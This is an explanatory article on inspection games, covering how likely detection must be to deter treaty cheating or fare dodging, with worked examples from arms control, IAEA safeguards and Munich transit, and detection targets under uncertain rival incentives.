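# Inspection games with an unknown rival: how likely must detection be to deter cheating?

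## What is an inspection game, and what is a rival's type?

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a situation in which one party, the inspector, checks whether another, the inspectee, keeps an agreement it may want to break. The negotiations over a nuclear test ban in the early 1960s are an example. Seismographs could detect a tremor from far away, but somebody would have to visit the site to learn whether a bomb or an earthquake had caused it. The United States asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. O'Neill (1990) recounts in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* that the talks stalled on that difference and did not produce a complete ban.

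Whether three visits are enough depends partly on seismology and partly on how much a secret test would be worth to the government conducting it. A government may take a considerable risk if it expects to gain a decisive new weapon, but it needs little watching if it would learn little from one more explosion. Each side had to settle on a level of inspection while only guessing at the other's motives, and game theory has a standard way to represent such a guess.

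### Players, payoffs and errors

In the simplest inspection game, an inspectee chooses whether to comply or violate, and an inspector chooses whether to inspect. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) sets both players' payoffs to zero when the inspectee complies and the inspector does not inspect, and measures all other payoffs relative to that outcome.

| Outcome | Inspector's payoff | Inspectee's payoff |
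|---|---|---|
| The inspectee complies and no alarm sounds | 0 | 0 |
| The inspectee violates and the inspector detects it | −a | −b |
| The inspectee violates and the inspector misses it | −c | d |
| The inspectee complies and the inspector raises a false alarm | −e | −f |

The inspectee gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one. The inspector loses an amount a when it detects a violation and a larger amount c when it misses one. Even a detected violation is a loss for the inspector because it would rather there were no violation at all, so its first aim is to deter.

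The loss b comes from the consequences of detection, since detection by itself does the violator no harm. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, examined how likely a violator was to ignore the risk of detection unless it feared consequences that outweighed its gains. The consequences Ikle considered include the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political response, and military measures that restore the old balance or go beyond it. All of these are part of b, and most depend on decisions that other governments make afterward.

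An inspector can miss a violation or raise a false alarm by accusing an inspectee that has complied. In the literature, β is the probability of a miss and α is the probability of a false alarm. The detection probability p, the chance that a violation is detected if one takes place, is therefore 1 − β. In practice, p has to cover every step from choosing a site to reading the evidence there. If inspectors visit half the sites at random, and detect a violation eight times in ten when they visit the site where it took place, p is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

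Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose the inspector treats every tremor above a certain strength as a suspected test. If it lowers that threshold, it will miss fewer tests but mistake more earthquakes for tests. If it never raises an alarm, α is 0 and β is 1, and if it always raises one, α is 1 and β is 0. Avenhaus requires α + β to be less than 1 for any serious statistical test, which means that an alarm must be more likely after a violation than after compliance.

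Both players lose from a false alarm and from a detected violation, so the game is not zero-sum. Akira Okada, in his foreword to *Inspection Games over Time* by Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), connects this with the purpose of the analysis. An inspector that assumes a violation will occur and only wants to find it quickly can plan with technical quantities such as detection probabilities. To analyse whether the inspectee will violate at all, the inspector also needs the payoffs, which Okada calls political parameters. An engineer can measure α and β by testing the equipment, but d and b are the inspectee's own valuations. In the basic model, the deterrence threshold is the detection probability above which the inspectee does better by complying than by violating, and it depends only on the gain ratio r = d/b.

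A solution to the game is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone. Often no pair of fixed choices meets that condition. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, explains that the inspector prefers to save the visit unless the inspectee violates, while the inspectee prefers to violate unless a visit is coming, so one side always wants to change its choice. Avenhaus finds the same pattern on the Munich trams and trains. With a single ticket inspector in the whole network, many passengers would ride free, but if inspectors checked everyone, all would pay and the inspectors would collect no fines. The equilibrium in such cases is a mixed strategy, in which each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other side nothing to gain by switching.

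### A violator who plans around the inspector

Factory quality control also involves inspecting samples, with the risk of misses and false alarms. But Avenhaus and Krieger exclude quality control and the prevention of random accidents from their subject because nobody there acts strategically against the inspector. They also exclude searches, such as a destroyer hunting a submarine, because the submarine breaks no rule by hiding.

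An inspector needs to be unpredictable when a rival can choose where to cheat. Suppose a plant has ten buildings and the inspector can search two of them thoroughly. If a fault strikes one building at random, the inspector finds it with probability 0.2, whether it searches the same two buildings every year or draws them by lot. But if a manager is choosing where to put a forbidden workshop and the inspector always searches the same two buildings, the manager will use one of the other eight, and the detection probability falls to zero. Drawing the two buildings by lot takes the same effort and keeps the probability at 0.2 wherever the workshop goes.

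*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) starts from the premise that the inspectee may tamper with the collection of items or events from which the inspector draws a sample. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) puts this in statistical terms, with the inspector testing a hypothesis using data that the inspectee can manipulate.

Reliability engineers usually assume that they know how often a machine breaks down. The inspector then only has to optimise against that pattern, as Rothenstein and Zamir (2002) note in *Imperfect Inspection Games over Time*. In a game, however, the analyst deduces the probability of a violation from the situation, and that probability changes when the inspections change. O'Neill gives an example from outside arms control, the size of the American petroleum reserve. Planners who treat the likelihood of an oil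 embargo as given tend to recommend too large a reserve, because they overlook that a larger reserve makes an embargo less tempting.

### Harsanyi's types

So far we have assumed that the inspector knows the payoffs. This is reasonable for a Munich passenger, whose gain from riding free is the price of the ticket, but an inspector cannot look up the gain from a secret weapons test. Until the 1960s, game theory had no good method for players who do not know each other's payoffs. The economist John Harsanyi explained why in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967). The inspector's plan depends on what it believes about the inspectee's gain. The inspectee's plan depends on what it thinks the inspector believes, so the inspector must form a belief about that too, and so on without end.

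Harsanyi's remedy was to add a lottery at the start of the game. Suppose an urn holds ten tickets, of which seven read "small gain" and three read "large gain". Before anyone acts, one ticket is drawn at random and shown only to the inspectee. The inspector knows what the urn contains, and the inspectee knows that the inspector knows. The ticket represents the inspectee's type, meaning its private payoffs. The proportions in the urn, 0.7 and 0.3, are the inspector's prior belief, which is the probability it gives to each type before it sees any evidence.

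With the lottery in place, both players know the rules of the game, and the inspector lacks only the result of the draw. Game theorists already knew how to analyze games in which one player does not observe a move. A strategy for the inspectee is now a rule that assigns an action to every possible ticket, for instance to comply if the gain is small and to violate if it is large. Under this rule, the inspector faces a violation with probability 0.3, the chance of a large gain, although neither type randomizes. In an equilibrium, the inspector's strategy is a best reply to the inspectee's rule, and each type's action is a best reply to the inspector's strategy.

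Harsanyi's lottery represents subjective probabilities and doesn't imply that a real rival, such as the Soviet Union, was chosen at random. He also offered another picture, in which each player is drawn at random from an imaginary population of different types. Both sides are assumed to know the same basic probabilities, which is a demanding assumption. Rival governments may well disagree about them, and Harsanyi extended the theory to cover such disagreement. This matters less in an inspection game if the inspectee can see the inspection plan, because it then needs only the detection probability and its own payoffs to decide.

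A type in Harsanyi's sense can include much more than a player's gain, such as its resources, attitudes and beliefs about others. It can even include which actions the player can take, because an unavailable action has the same effect on the game as one with an extremely low payoff. An inspector who doubts whether a state has the engineers to cheat can therefore add "unable to cheat" as another type. For most questions about deterrence, though, the gain ratio is enough. Other models of rivalry use similar types. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* by Baliga and Sjöström (2004), each state's private type is its propensity to arm. With probability close to one, each state would most like neither side to acquire new weapons, but would rather arm if it expected the other to.

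The inspector is therefore uncertain about both what the rival did and what it wants. Harsanyi insisted on separating these two kinds of uncertainty. In his terms, a player has imperfect information when it has not observed earlier moves, and incomplete information when it does not know the rules of the game, including the payoffs. Better sensors reduce uncertainty about what the rival did, but do much less to show what it wants. A clean inspection record is weak evidence of that too, because a state that has nothing to gain from cheating will comply, and so will one that would like to cheat but thinks the inspectors are too likely to catch it.

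Arms control analysts ran into this problem before Harsanyi's paper appeared. Averch (1963), in *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, argued that even with adequate inspection it might be hard to tell a Soviet Union seeking superiority from one content with stable deterrence. A state seeking superiority could have good reasons to sign and keep certain agreements. The memorandum was part of a wider effort at RAND to find ways to distinguish "cooperative" from "uncooperative" opponents, which game theorists would now call types.

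### From the test ban to chemical weapons

Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, divide the work on arms control into three phases. The first, from 1961 to 1968, focused mainly on the test ban, and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious studies. The typical problem was how an inspector with a quota of visits should respond to a series of suspicious events, when each visit used leaves fewer for later. In the smallest version of Dresher's game, there are two periods and one visit, the inspectee intends to violate once, and its loss from being caught equals its gain from succeeding. Under von Stengel's general solution, the inspector should use the visit in the first period with probability one third. Saving the visit is usually better because the inspectee knows when it has been used and can then violate in the second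 period without risk.

Harsanyi and other prominent game theorists advised the disarmament agency from 1966 to 1968, according to the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*. By then, the journal already had the first version of his paper on types.

From 1968 to about 1985, research on inspection games focused on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Under the treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. It relies heavily on material accountancy, which compares the amount of material that should be in a plant with the amount measured there. Measurements are never exact, so some discrepancy appears even when no material has been diverted. The early test-ban studies had paid little attention to measurement errors, but the models of this period used statistical decision theory, with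 its error probabilities α and β, to account for them.

After 1985, states signed agreements on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons, with far more intrusive verification than before. In the same years, nuclear safeguards appeared to have failed in Iraq and North Korea. Avenhaus and colleagues describe how modellers responded by studying how the technical and political sides of verification interact. Modellers have also applied inspection games to tax auditing, insurance, pollution control and fare dodging.

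### The complaint that the models assume cheating

Arms control officials and political scientists have often objected that analysts always assume a state might cheat, even after ratifying an agreement. This assumption can sound like an accusation to a government that signed in good faith.

Avenhaus uses the definition of equilibrium to justify analysing violations. Compliance is an equilibrium only if the inspectee would not do better by violating, and establishing that requires working out how it would fare if it did. An analyst who left out violations to be courteous could not distinguish a treaty with excellent inspections from one with none. An inspector can also analyse violations without expecting them. It can put 99 per cent of its prior belief on a type that has nothing to gain from cheating and still ask what the types that make up the remaining one per cent would do. The analysis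 would be pointless only if every conceivable type had nothing to gain, in which case inspections would be pointless too.

This seems logically right, but it does not guarantee the diplomats full compliance. In Avenhaus's version with false alarms, where the inspector can choose not to inspect, certain compliance is not an equilibrium. If the inspectee were sure to comply, inspections could produce only false alarms, so the inspector would do better to stop them, and the inspectee would then gain by violating. The inspectee does comply fully if the inspector announces its plan and commits to carrying it out, an approach that goes back to Maschler (1966), *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*.

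## How likely must detection be when the gain from cheating is known?

Suppose the inspector knows the inspectee's gain d and loss b exactly, and never raises a false alarm. Complying is worth 0, while a violation brings a gain of d with probability 1 − p and a loss of b with probability p. The expected payoff from violating is therefore

d(1 − p) − bp.

Complying is the better choice when this is negative, which means that bp must exceed d(1 − p). Solving for p gives the deterrence threshold that Avenhaus derives:

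p > d/(b + d) = r/(1 + r).

A government that could gain 10 and lose 40 therefore needs exactly as much watching as one that could gain 1 and lose 4.

| Gain ratio r | Deterrence threshold for p | Highest probability of a miss that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The threshold rises steeply at first and then flattens. Raising r from 0.25 to 1 adds 0.30 to it, while raising r from 9 to 19 adds only 0.05. The inspectee complies when the odds of detection, p/(1 − p), are greater than r. These odds can grow without limit, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so each equal increase in r raises the threshold by less than the one before.

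The last few hundredths of detection probability, p, are hard to gain, because going from 0.90 to 0.95 means halving the chance of a miss. Suppose each look at a site has an even chance of revealing a violation, independent of the other looks. Two looks are enough to deter an inspectee with a gain ratio of 2, but a ratio of 9 takes four and a ratio of 19 takes five. Real looks are seldom independent, since a workshop hidden well enough to escape one team may well escape the next. In that case p levels off somewhere below 1, and more looks won't deter an inspectee whose threshold is above that level.

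A larger loss helps deter cheating as much as better detection does. With r = 4, doubling b reduces the ratio to 2 and the threshold from 0.80 to 0.67. When b is zero, the payoff from violating is d(1 − p), which is positive for every p below 1. A violator that is caught then ends up no worse off than if it had complied, so it loses nothing by trying. This formalizes Ikle's concern about violators who fear no consequences.

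A detection probability just above the threshold makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a violation can still be more likely to succeed than to fail. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives an example in which two countries agree to pause the development of the most advanced AI systems. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause. A country that secretly resumes gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if the other does and the race restarts. So d is 0.7, b is 1.5 and the threshold is about 0.32. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. If the other country also wanted to limit the chance of success to 10 per cent, it would need a p of 0.90, which in Gan's model takes about six times as much monitoring as the threshold does.

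### Ticket inspectors in Munich

In the basic model, an inspector that can raise the probability of detection above the threshold gets full compliance. Avenhaus leaves the cost of inspecting out of that model, so the inspector has no reason to stop inspecting when everybody complies. His model of ticket inspection on the Munich transport network includes that cost, and in it some passengers always ride without paying.

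Suppose a ticket costs 3 marks, the fine is 60 marks and checking one passenger costs the network 1.50 marks. A passenger with a ticket pays 3 marks. One without a ticket pays 60 marks if checked and nothing otherwise. The two choices cost the same on average if inspectors check one passenger in twenty, because 0.05 × 60 = 3. The equilibrium probability of inspection is therefore the fare divided by the fine. The basic model gives the same threshold, because a fare dodger gains 3 marks if not checked and loses 57 marks (the fine less the fare) if checked, and 3/(3 + 57) = 0.05.

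A check costs the network 1.50 marks and brings in 60 marks when the passenger has no ticket, so checks break even when 1.50/60, or 2.5 per cent, of passengers ride free. If fewer did, checks would lose money and the network would cut them back, tempting more passengers to ride free. If more did, extra checks would earn a profit. The share of fare dodgers is therefore the cost of a check divided by the fine, and the ticket price has no effect on it. Dodgers save nothing on average, because their fines add up to the fares they avoided.

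Avenhaus studied the problem after Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In equilibrium, fines should exactly cover the cost of the checks. Munich's actual fare, fine and control rate roughly fitted the first formula, but the inspectors were evidently finding only half as many dodgers as the second predicts. Avenhaus suggests that habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away before the check, and that the inspectors took too little account of differences in how often and when passengers travel. If habitual dodgers did get away, the control rate overstated the probability of detection for people who set out to cheat.

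### Do heavier fines reduce cheating?

If Munich doubled its fine to 120 marks, the control rate in the example would fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and the share of fare dodgers from 2.5 to 1.25 per cent. The fall in cheating depends on the network keeping the fines, which makes each dodger it catches worth twice as much.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out the standard version, in which the inspector receives a fixed reward for each offender it catches. If an inspection costs 1 and the reward is 4, the inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when a quarter of citizens offend. If the gain from an offence is 4, citizens are indifferent between offending and complying when the inspection rate is 0.4 with a penalty of 10, or 0.1 with a penalty of 40. A quarter of citizens offend in both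 cases, so the heavier penalty reduces inspections by three quarters but does not reduce offences.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, drew this conclusion about speeding drivers and the police. In his view, analysts who treat a police patrol like rain, as a risk with a given probability, make much the same mistake as O'Neill's planners did over the oil embargo. Police who expect drivers to slow down have less reason to patrol. If he is right, governments that tighten the sanctions in a treaty may get fewer inspections and just as much cheating.

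The result depends on several conditions. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, points out that the penalty itself must have no value to the enforcer, which rules out the Munich case. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, show that the result also fails when the enforcer moves first, as an inspector does when it announces a plan it must carry out. They find that even when both sides move at once, the result holds only if the players choose among a few separate actions and the change in payoffs is small enough.

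The numbers above show why the size of a change in the penalty matters. If the penalty were 3 and the gain 4, an offender would profit even when caught, so everybody would offend. Raising the penalty to 5 cuts the share of offenders to a quarter, but raising it from 5 to 50 leaves that share unchanged. Franckx finds a similar pattern for a firm that chooses among several levels of spending on, for example, pollution control. The schedule of fines determines which levels the firm considers, and a large change can make it consider different ones. A small change affects only how often the agency inspects. If an inspection costs the agency more than it gains from catching even the worst offender, it never inspects, so fines have no effect.

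Some researchers question whether real players would settle into the mixed equilibrium. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studies one far-sighted inspector facing a population of short-sighted would-be offenders with limited rationality. Ishikawa and Fontanari assume that citizens and inspectors copy others who are doing better. In very large populations, the offence rate then circles around the equilibrium without reaching it. In the example, it still averages a quarter over a cycle, whatever the penalty.

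In their simulations with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, chance eventually pushes the population to an extreme where everybody offends or nobody does. Crime was almost certain to end when penalties were either very high or barely above the gain, and most likely to take over at penalties in between. The simulations model large groups of people who imitate each other, so the result is hard to apply to an agreement between a few governments that each employ analysts to study the others.

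For treaties, the more important condition is that the inspector saves something by not inspecting. Avenhaus and Krieger leave inspection costs out of the inspector's payoffs because the member states of an organisation such as the IAEA fix its budget and number of visits in advance. Such an inspector has no reason to skip a visit when it expects compliance, so heavier consequences lower the detection probability needed for deterrence, as common sense suggests. The puzzle could still return when the member states set the next budget, if they take a long record of compliance as a reason to pay for fewer visits.

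### When the gain grows with time

A secret weapons test is over in a moment, but other violations benefit the inspectee more the longer they go undetected. To model these, Avenhaus and Krieger redefine d as the gain per unit of time, and the rest of this section uses d in that sense. A violation detected after time t gives the inspectee a net gain of dt − b. They also assume that a thorough inspection at the end of each year reveals every violation, so an inspectee that violates always incurs the loss b, and the only uncertainty is how much it gains first.

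In their main example, the year has four quarters, and the inspector can make one additional visit, called an interim inspection, at the end of the first, second or third. The visit reveals any violation already under way. The inspectee must decide in advance whether to violate and when to start, without knowing the date of the visit. The number of quarters that a violation lasts depends on both choices:

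| Start of the violation | Visit after quarter 1 | Visit after quarter 2 | Visit after quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the year | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Just after quarter 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Just after quarter 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Just after quarter 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the inspector always came after the first quarter, the inspectee would start immediately afterwards and have three quarters to itself. The inspector does best to choose among the three dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A violation that starts at the beginning of the year then lasts 1/3 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/6 × 3 = 11/6 quarters on average, or five and a half months. Starting after the first or second quarter gives the same average, and starting after the third gives less. The best the inspectee can expect from violating is therefore (11/6)d − b, so it complies if

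b/d > 11/6.

The loss must exceed what the inspectee would gain in five and a half months. Without the interim visit, a violation could run for all four quarters, and b/d would have to exceed 4. Most of the improvement comes from having a visit at all. A visit always made at mid-year would lower the requirement to 2, and choosing the date at random lowers it by only another 1/6, to 11/6. But a random date has a practical advantage, because the inspector can use the same probabilities whatever the values of b and d.

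Interim visits can also miss violations, and Avenhaus and Krieger calculate how much larger the loss must then be. If the visit has a detection probability of 0.8, b/d must exceed about 2.07. At 0.5 it must exceed 2.67, and at 0.2 it must exceed 3.40, compared with 4 without any visit. Raising the detection probability from 0 to 0.2 therefore lowers the required ratio by 0.60, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 lowers it by 0.23, so an improvement helps more when the inspection is poor. This is because the inspection at the end of the year catches whatever the interim visit misses, so a miss delays detection but never prevents it.

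The requirement also depends on what the inspectee can see during the year. In a version Avenhaus describes, the single visit can come at any moment. If the inspectee can watch for the visit and decide as the year goes on, it can start cheating at once or wait until the inspector has left. The inspector's best reply is to come at mid-year, which leaves the inspectee half a year either way, so b must exceed the gain from half a year. If the inspectee cannot observe the visit, the inspector draws the date at random, and b need only exceed the gain from about 0.37 of a year. Avenhaus concludes from such comparisons that even an analyst who has solved many inspection problems can hardly predict the answer to a slightly different one.

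Some agreements have a deadline after which detection comes too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a study of routine inspections under formal agreements, calls this the critical time and defines it as the longest interval within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to meet its objectives. If the violator collects its whole gain at the deadline and nothing before, the basic formula applies again, with p as the probability of detection before the deadline. Gan uses p in this way. At the start of the AI pause, the leading country has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the other. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme started later would catch up faster. By 24 months into the pause, the leader would have less than six months to respond. The threshold stays at 0.32, but monitoring has to be about twice as intensive to reach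 it in the shorter time.

### Effective and efficient inspection

Officials often describe inspection systems as effective and efficient. Avenhaus and Krieger define a system as effective if compliance is the inspectee's equilibrium strategy, meaning that the system deters cheating, and as efficient if it achieves this at the lowest cost. By this definition, a system is either effective or not.

In the example with four quarters, suppose that b/d is 2.5. An interim visit is then effective if its detection probability is above 0.58, and efficient if it is barely above 0.58. A detection probability of 0.95 would also deter cheating, but the extra effort would not increase compliance.

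Several approaches may also achieve the same deterrence. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a store of spent nuclear fuel with 100 seals, each of which takes five minutes to check. They ask how many seals inspectors must check to keep the expected duration of a violation to two quarters, which deters any inspectee whose b/d is above 2.

| Interim visits per year | Detection probability of each visit | Seals checked per visit | Seals checked per year |
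|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 84 | 84 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 46 | 138 |

A single thorough visit takes the least work and travel, but checking 84 seals takes seven hours. If the inspectors cannot finish in a day and have to stay overnight, two or three shorter visits may cost less. The IAEA doesn't make this trade-off in practice, because the international community agrees on the frequency of visits and the inspection procedures, and provides the budget for them.

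Efficiency in this sense leaves no margin for error about the inspectee's payoffs. With b/d at 2.5, an efficient visit has a detection probability just above 0.58, the least that deters. If the gain per quarter is a fifth larger than the inspector thought, b/d is only 2.08 and the visit needs a detection probability of 0.79. The inspectee would then do better to violate, even if the inspector carried out its plan exactly.

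## How do beliefs about the rival's gain change the detection probability needed?

An inspector that doesn't know the rival's gain needs a margin, and the right size depends on what it believes about that gain. From here on, d is again the whole gain from an undetected violation, not the gain per unit of time.

The inspector's prior belief about r can take the form of a distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that the rival's gain ratio is x or less. Suppose the inspector settles on one detection probability p, and the rival knows both p and its own gain ratio. By the threshold that Avenhaus derives, the rival complies if r is below p/(1 − p). The probability of facing a rival that will violate is therefore

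1 − F(p/(1 − p)).

The tolerated risk ε is the highest value of this probability that the inspector will accept. Let q be the gain ratio that the rival stays at or below with probability 1 − ε, which statisticians call the (1 − ε) quantile of F. Setting p/(1 − p) equal to q gives the detection target:

p = q/(1 + q).

For example, suppose an inspector is 95 per cent sure that r is no more than 4, and accepts a 5 per cent risk. It needs a p of 4/5, or 0.80, whether it thinks a typical rival has a gain ratio of 0.1 or 2. This example and the ones below use invented numbers, and their results follow by arithmetic from the threshold.

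If the tolerated risk that p = 0.80 fails to deter the rival is 5 per cent, the chance of an undetected violation is at most 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 per cent, because inspectors still catch an undeterred rival four times in five.

### Planning for the average rival

Suppose the inspector believes there is a 90% chance that the rival's gain ratio is 0.25 and a 10% chance that it is 9. The low-gain type complies if p is above 0.20, and the high-gain type complies only if p is above 0.90.

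The average gain ratio is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.125, and an inspector that plans for this average will set p at 0.53. That deters the low-gain type, as would any p above 0.20, but it does not deter the high-gain type. Neither type has a gain ratio near 1.125, so raising p from 0.20 to 0.53 does not deter any additional type, although inspectors do catch the high-gain type more often.

Deterring both types takes a p of 0.90, whether the high-gain type has a probability of 0.5 or 0.001. If the inspector insists on deterring every possible type, the required p depends only on the largest gain ratio r it considers possible. Adding a type with a gain ratio of 99 would raise the required p to 0.99, even if that type had a probability of only 0.001. If the inspector sees no upper limit to r, no p below 1 will deter every type, so it has to accept some risk.

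Once the inspector accepts some risk, the detection probability it needs depends on how likely it thinks each type of rival is. In the two-type example, the target changes in a single jump. An inspector that tolerates a 10 per cent risk can ignore the high-gain type and aim for 0.20, but one that tolerates only 9 per cent must aim for 0.90.

Avenhaus and Krieger describe a controversy inside the IAEA over a related difficulty for inspectorates that deal with several states. Fixing an overall detection probability is equivalent to working with a state's gains and losses when the agency has only that state to deter, but not when it must deter several states with different incentives. Some IAEA administrators tried to use a single technical figure anyway, and the American statistician Carl Bennett commented, "They are looking for a technical solution of a political problem."

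In the two-type example, an inspectorate that could tell the types apart would aim for a detection probability of 0.20 in low-gain states and 0.90 in high-gain states. If it can't tell them apart, or has to treat all member states alike, it must either aim for 0.90 everywhere or leave the high-gain states undeterred.

### When is the higher target worth its cost?

The quantile rule takes the tolerated risk as given. To choose that risk sensibly, the inspector has to compare the cost of inspections with the damage from violations.

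Suppose the inspector loses 100 from an undetected violation and 20 from a detected one. The cost of inspection rises in proportion to p, and raising p from 0.20 to 0.90 costs 20. At a p of 0.20, only the high-gain type violates, and the inspector loses an average of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 100 = 84 when it does. If π is the probability that the rival is the high-gain type, the inspector's expected loss from violations is 84π. Raising p to 0.90 removes that loss, so it is worth the extra 20 if π is above 20/84, or about 0.24.

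The table shows the expected cost of three plans, counting violations and any inspection beyond the level of p = 0.20.

| Probability of the high-gain type | p = 0.20 | p set for the average gain ratio | p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 15.2 (p = 0.53) | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 25.2 | 27.7 (p = 0.74) | 20.0 |

In this example, a target between 0.20 and 0.90 is never the cheapest. Extra inspection in that range only turns some undetected violations into detected ones, saving 80 each time. If π is below 0.36, that saving is less than the cost of the extra inspections. If π is higher, the saving exceeds the cost, but raising the target to 0.90 is cheaper still because it prevents the violation altogether.

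The result depends heavily on the damage from a missed violation. If that damage were 1,000 instead of 100, the higher target would be worthwhile once π passed 0.025. A government that fears a catastrophe can therefore reasonably demand a p of 0.90 even when it is 97 per cent sure that its rival is harmless. Another government with the same beliefs but less to fear from a violation might settle for 0.20.

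When F is smooth instead of having two steps, the inspector can make the same comparison for each small increase in p. Let C(p) be the cost of inspection, and let a and c be the inspector's losses from a detected and an undetected violation. A violation then costs it L(p) = ap + c(1 − p) on average, and the inspector's total expected cost is

C(p) + [1 − F(p/(1 − p))] × L(p).

Raising p slightly has two benefits. Some types that would have violated now comply, and inspectors catch more of the types that still violate. If the best p lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two benefits together equal the extra cost of inspection at that point. With f as the density of F and q = p/(1 − p), the condition is

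C′(p) = f(q) × L(p)/(1 − p)² + [1 − F(q)] × (c − a).

The factor 1/(1 − p)² grows with p because the threshold flattens at high gain ratios. Raising the detection probability from 0.50 to 0.51 extends deterrence from a gain ratio of 1 to 1.04, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 extends deterrence from 9 to 10.1. Whether the second increase is worth more depends on how likely the inspector thinks it is that the gain ratio lies between 9 and 10.1.

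### Two beliefs with the same median

The quantile rule depends on extreme gain ratios, which most inspectors would find harder to guess than a typical one. Suppose two inspectors agree that the rival's gain ratio r is as likely to be above 1 as below it. One of them holds an exponential belief, in which the probability that r exceeds a given number halves each time that number rises by 1. The chance that r exceeds 2 is then a quarter, and the chance that it exceeds 3 is an eighth.

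The other inspector holds a log-normal belief, in which the logarithm of the gain ratio r follows a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 1.5. This inspector gives a probability of about two thirds to a ratio between 0.22 and 4.5, and doesn't consider much larger ones far-fetched.

| Tolerated risk ε | Target under the exponential belief | Target under the log-normal belief |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
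| 25% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.87 | 0.97 |

Raising the detection probability from 0.81 to 0.92 cuts the chance of a miss by more than half, from 19 to 8 per cent. If looks are again independent and each has an even chance of detecting cheating, the exponential belief requires three looks at either a 5 or a 1 per cent risk. The log-normal belief requires four looks at 5 per cent and six at 1 per cent.

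If the inspectors set the detection probability p at 0.81, the target under the exponential belief, but the log-normal belief is right, the chance that the rival is undeterred is 16 per cent instead of 5. Inspectors holding different beliefs would also disagree about whether to go beyond 0.90. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.91 increases the chance of deterrence by 0.1 percentage points under the exponential belief and by 1 percentage point under the log-normal one.

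Planning for the average is no safer with these smoother beliefs. A few very large values raise the average gain ratio to 1.44 under the exponential belief and 3.08 under the log-normal one. Targets based on these averages would leave a 37 per cent chance that the rival is undeterred under the exponential belief and a 23 per cent chance under the log-normal one.

For a log-normal belief with median m, the quantile rule has a simple form:

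ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln m + zσ,

where z is 1.64 for a tolerated risk of 5 per cent and 2.33 for 1 per cent. Greater uncertainty therefore raises the target even when the typical rival stays the same. At a 5 per cent risk, increasing σ from 1.5 to 2 raises the target from 0.92 to 0.96. Doubling the median gain ratio has about the same effect.

Better evidence about ordinary rivals does little to settle such a dispute, because it mostly concerns the middle of the distribution. Extreme gains are rare, and some, such as the value of a secret AI programme to the state that runs it, may have no close precedent. The inspector can update its belief on new evidence while an agreement is in force, as in a model by O'Neill, but it has to choose its initial target before the agreement starts.

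Governments can also disagree about ε while sharing the same F. The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, distinguishes two reasons why states feel differently about their security. They differ in how threatening they think the other side is, and in how much they are willing to give up for more security. In the quantile rule, the perceived threat is part of F, and the willingness to make sacrifices for security helps determine ε.

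Jervis uses Britain and France between the world wars as an example. Throughout the period, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did, and Britain was more hopeful that conciliation could turn Germany into a supporter of the existing order. Just after the First World War, France was also willing to give up more for security, and kept a larger army. If the two governments had negotiated a detection target for German disarmament, France would have had both reasons to ask for a higher one, however good the monitoring equipment was.

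### Fearful and greedy rivals

A rival may want to cheat to gain an advantage or because it fears that the other side is cheating. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), compares two theories of war that correspond to these motives. In the spiral model, states arm because they feel insecure, and their preparations make others insecure. In deterrence theory, wars begin because states fail to build the military strength and make the credible threats needed to dissuade a challenger. The usual examples are 1914 for the spiral and British conciliation of Germany in the 1930s for the failure of deterrence, though Jervis notes that neither history closely fits its model.

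Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, give a formal version of the spiral with two types of state. A normal state gets 1 if both sides are peaceful and 0 if both are aggressive. It gets g, which is less than 1, if it is aggressive towards a peaceful rival, and −l if it is peaceful towards an aggressive one. A bad state is always aggressive. If both sides move at once, and normal states expect each other to be peaceful, peace is possible only if neither side thinks the other is bad with a probability above

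(1 − g)/(1 − g + l).

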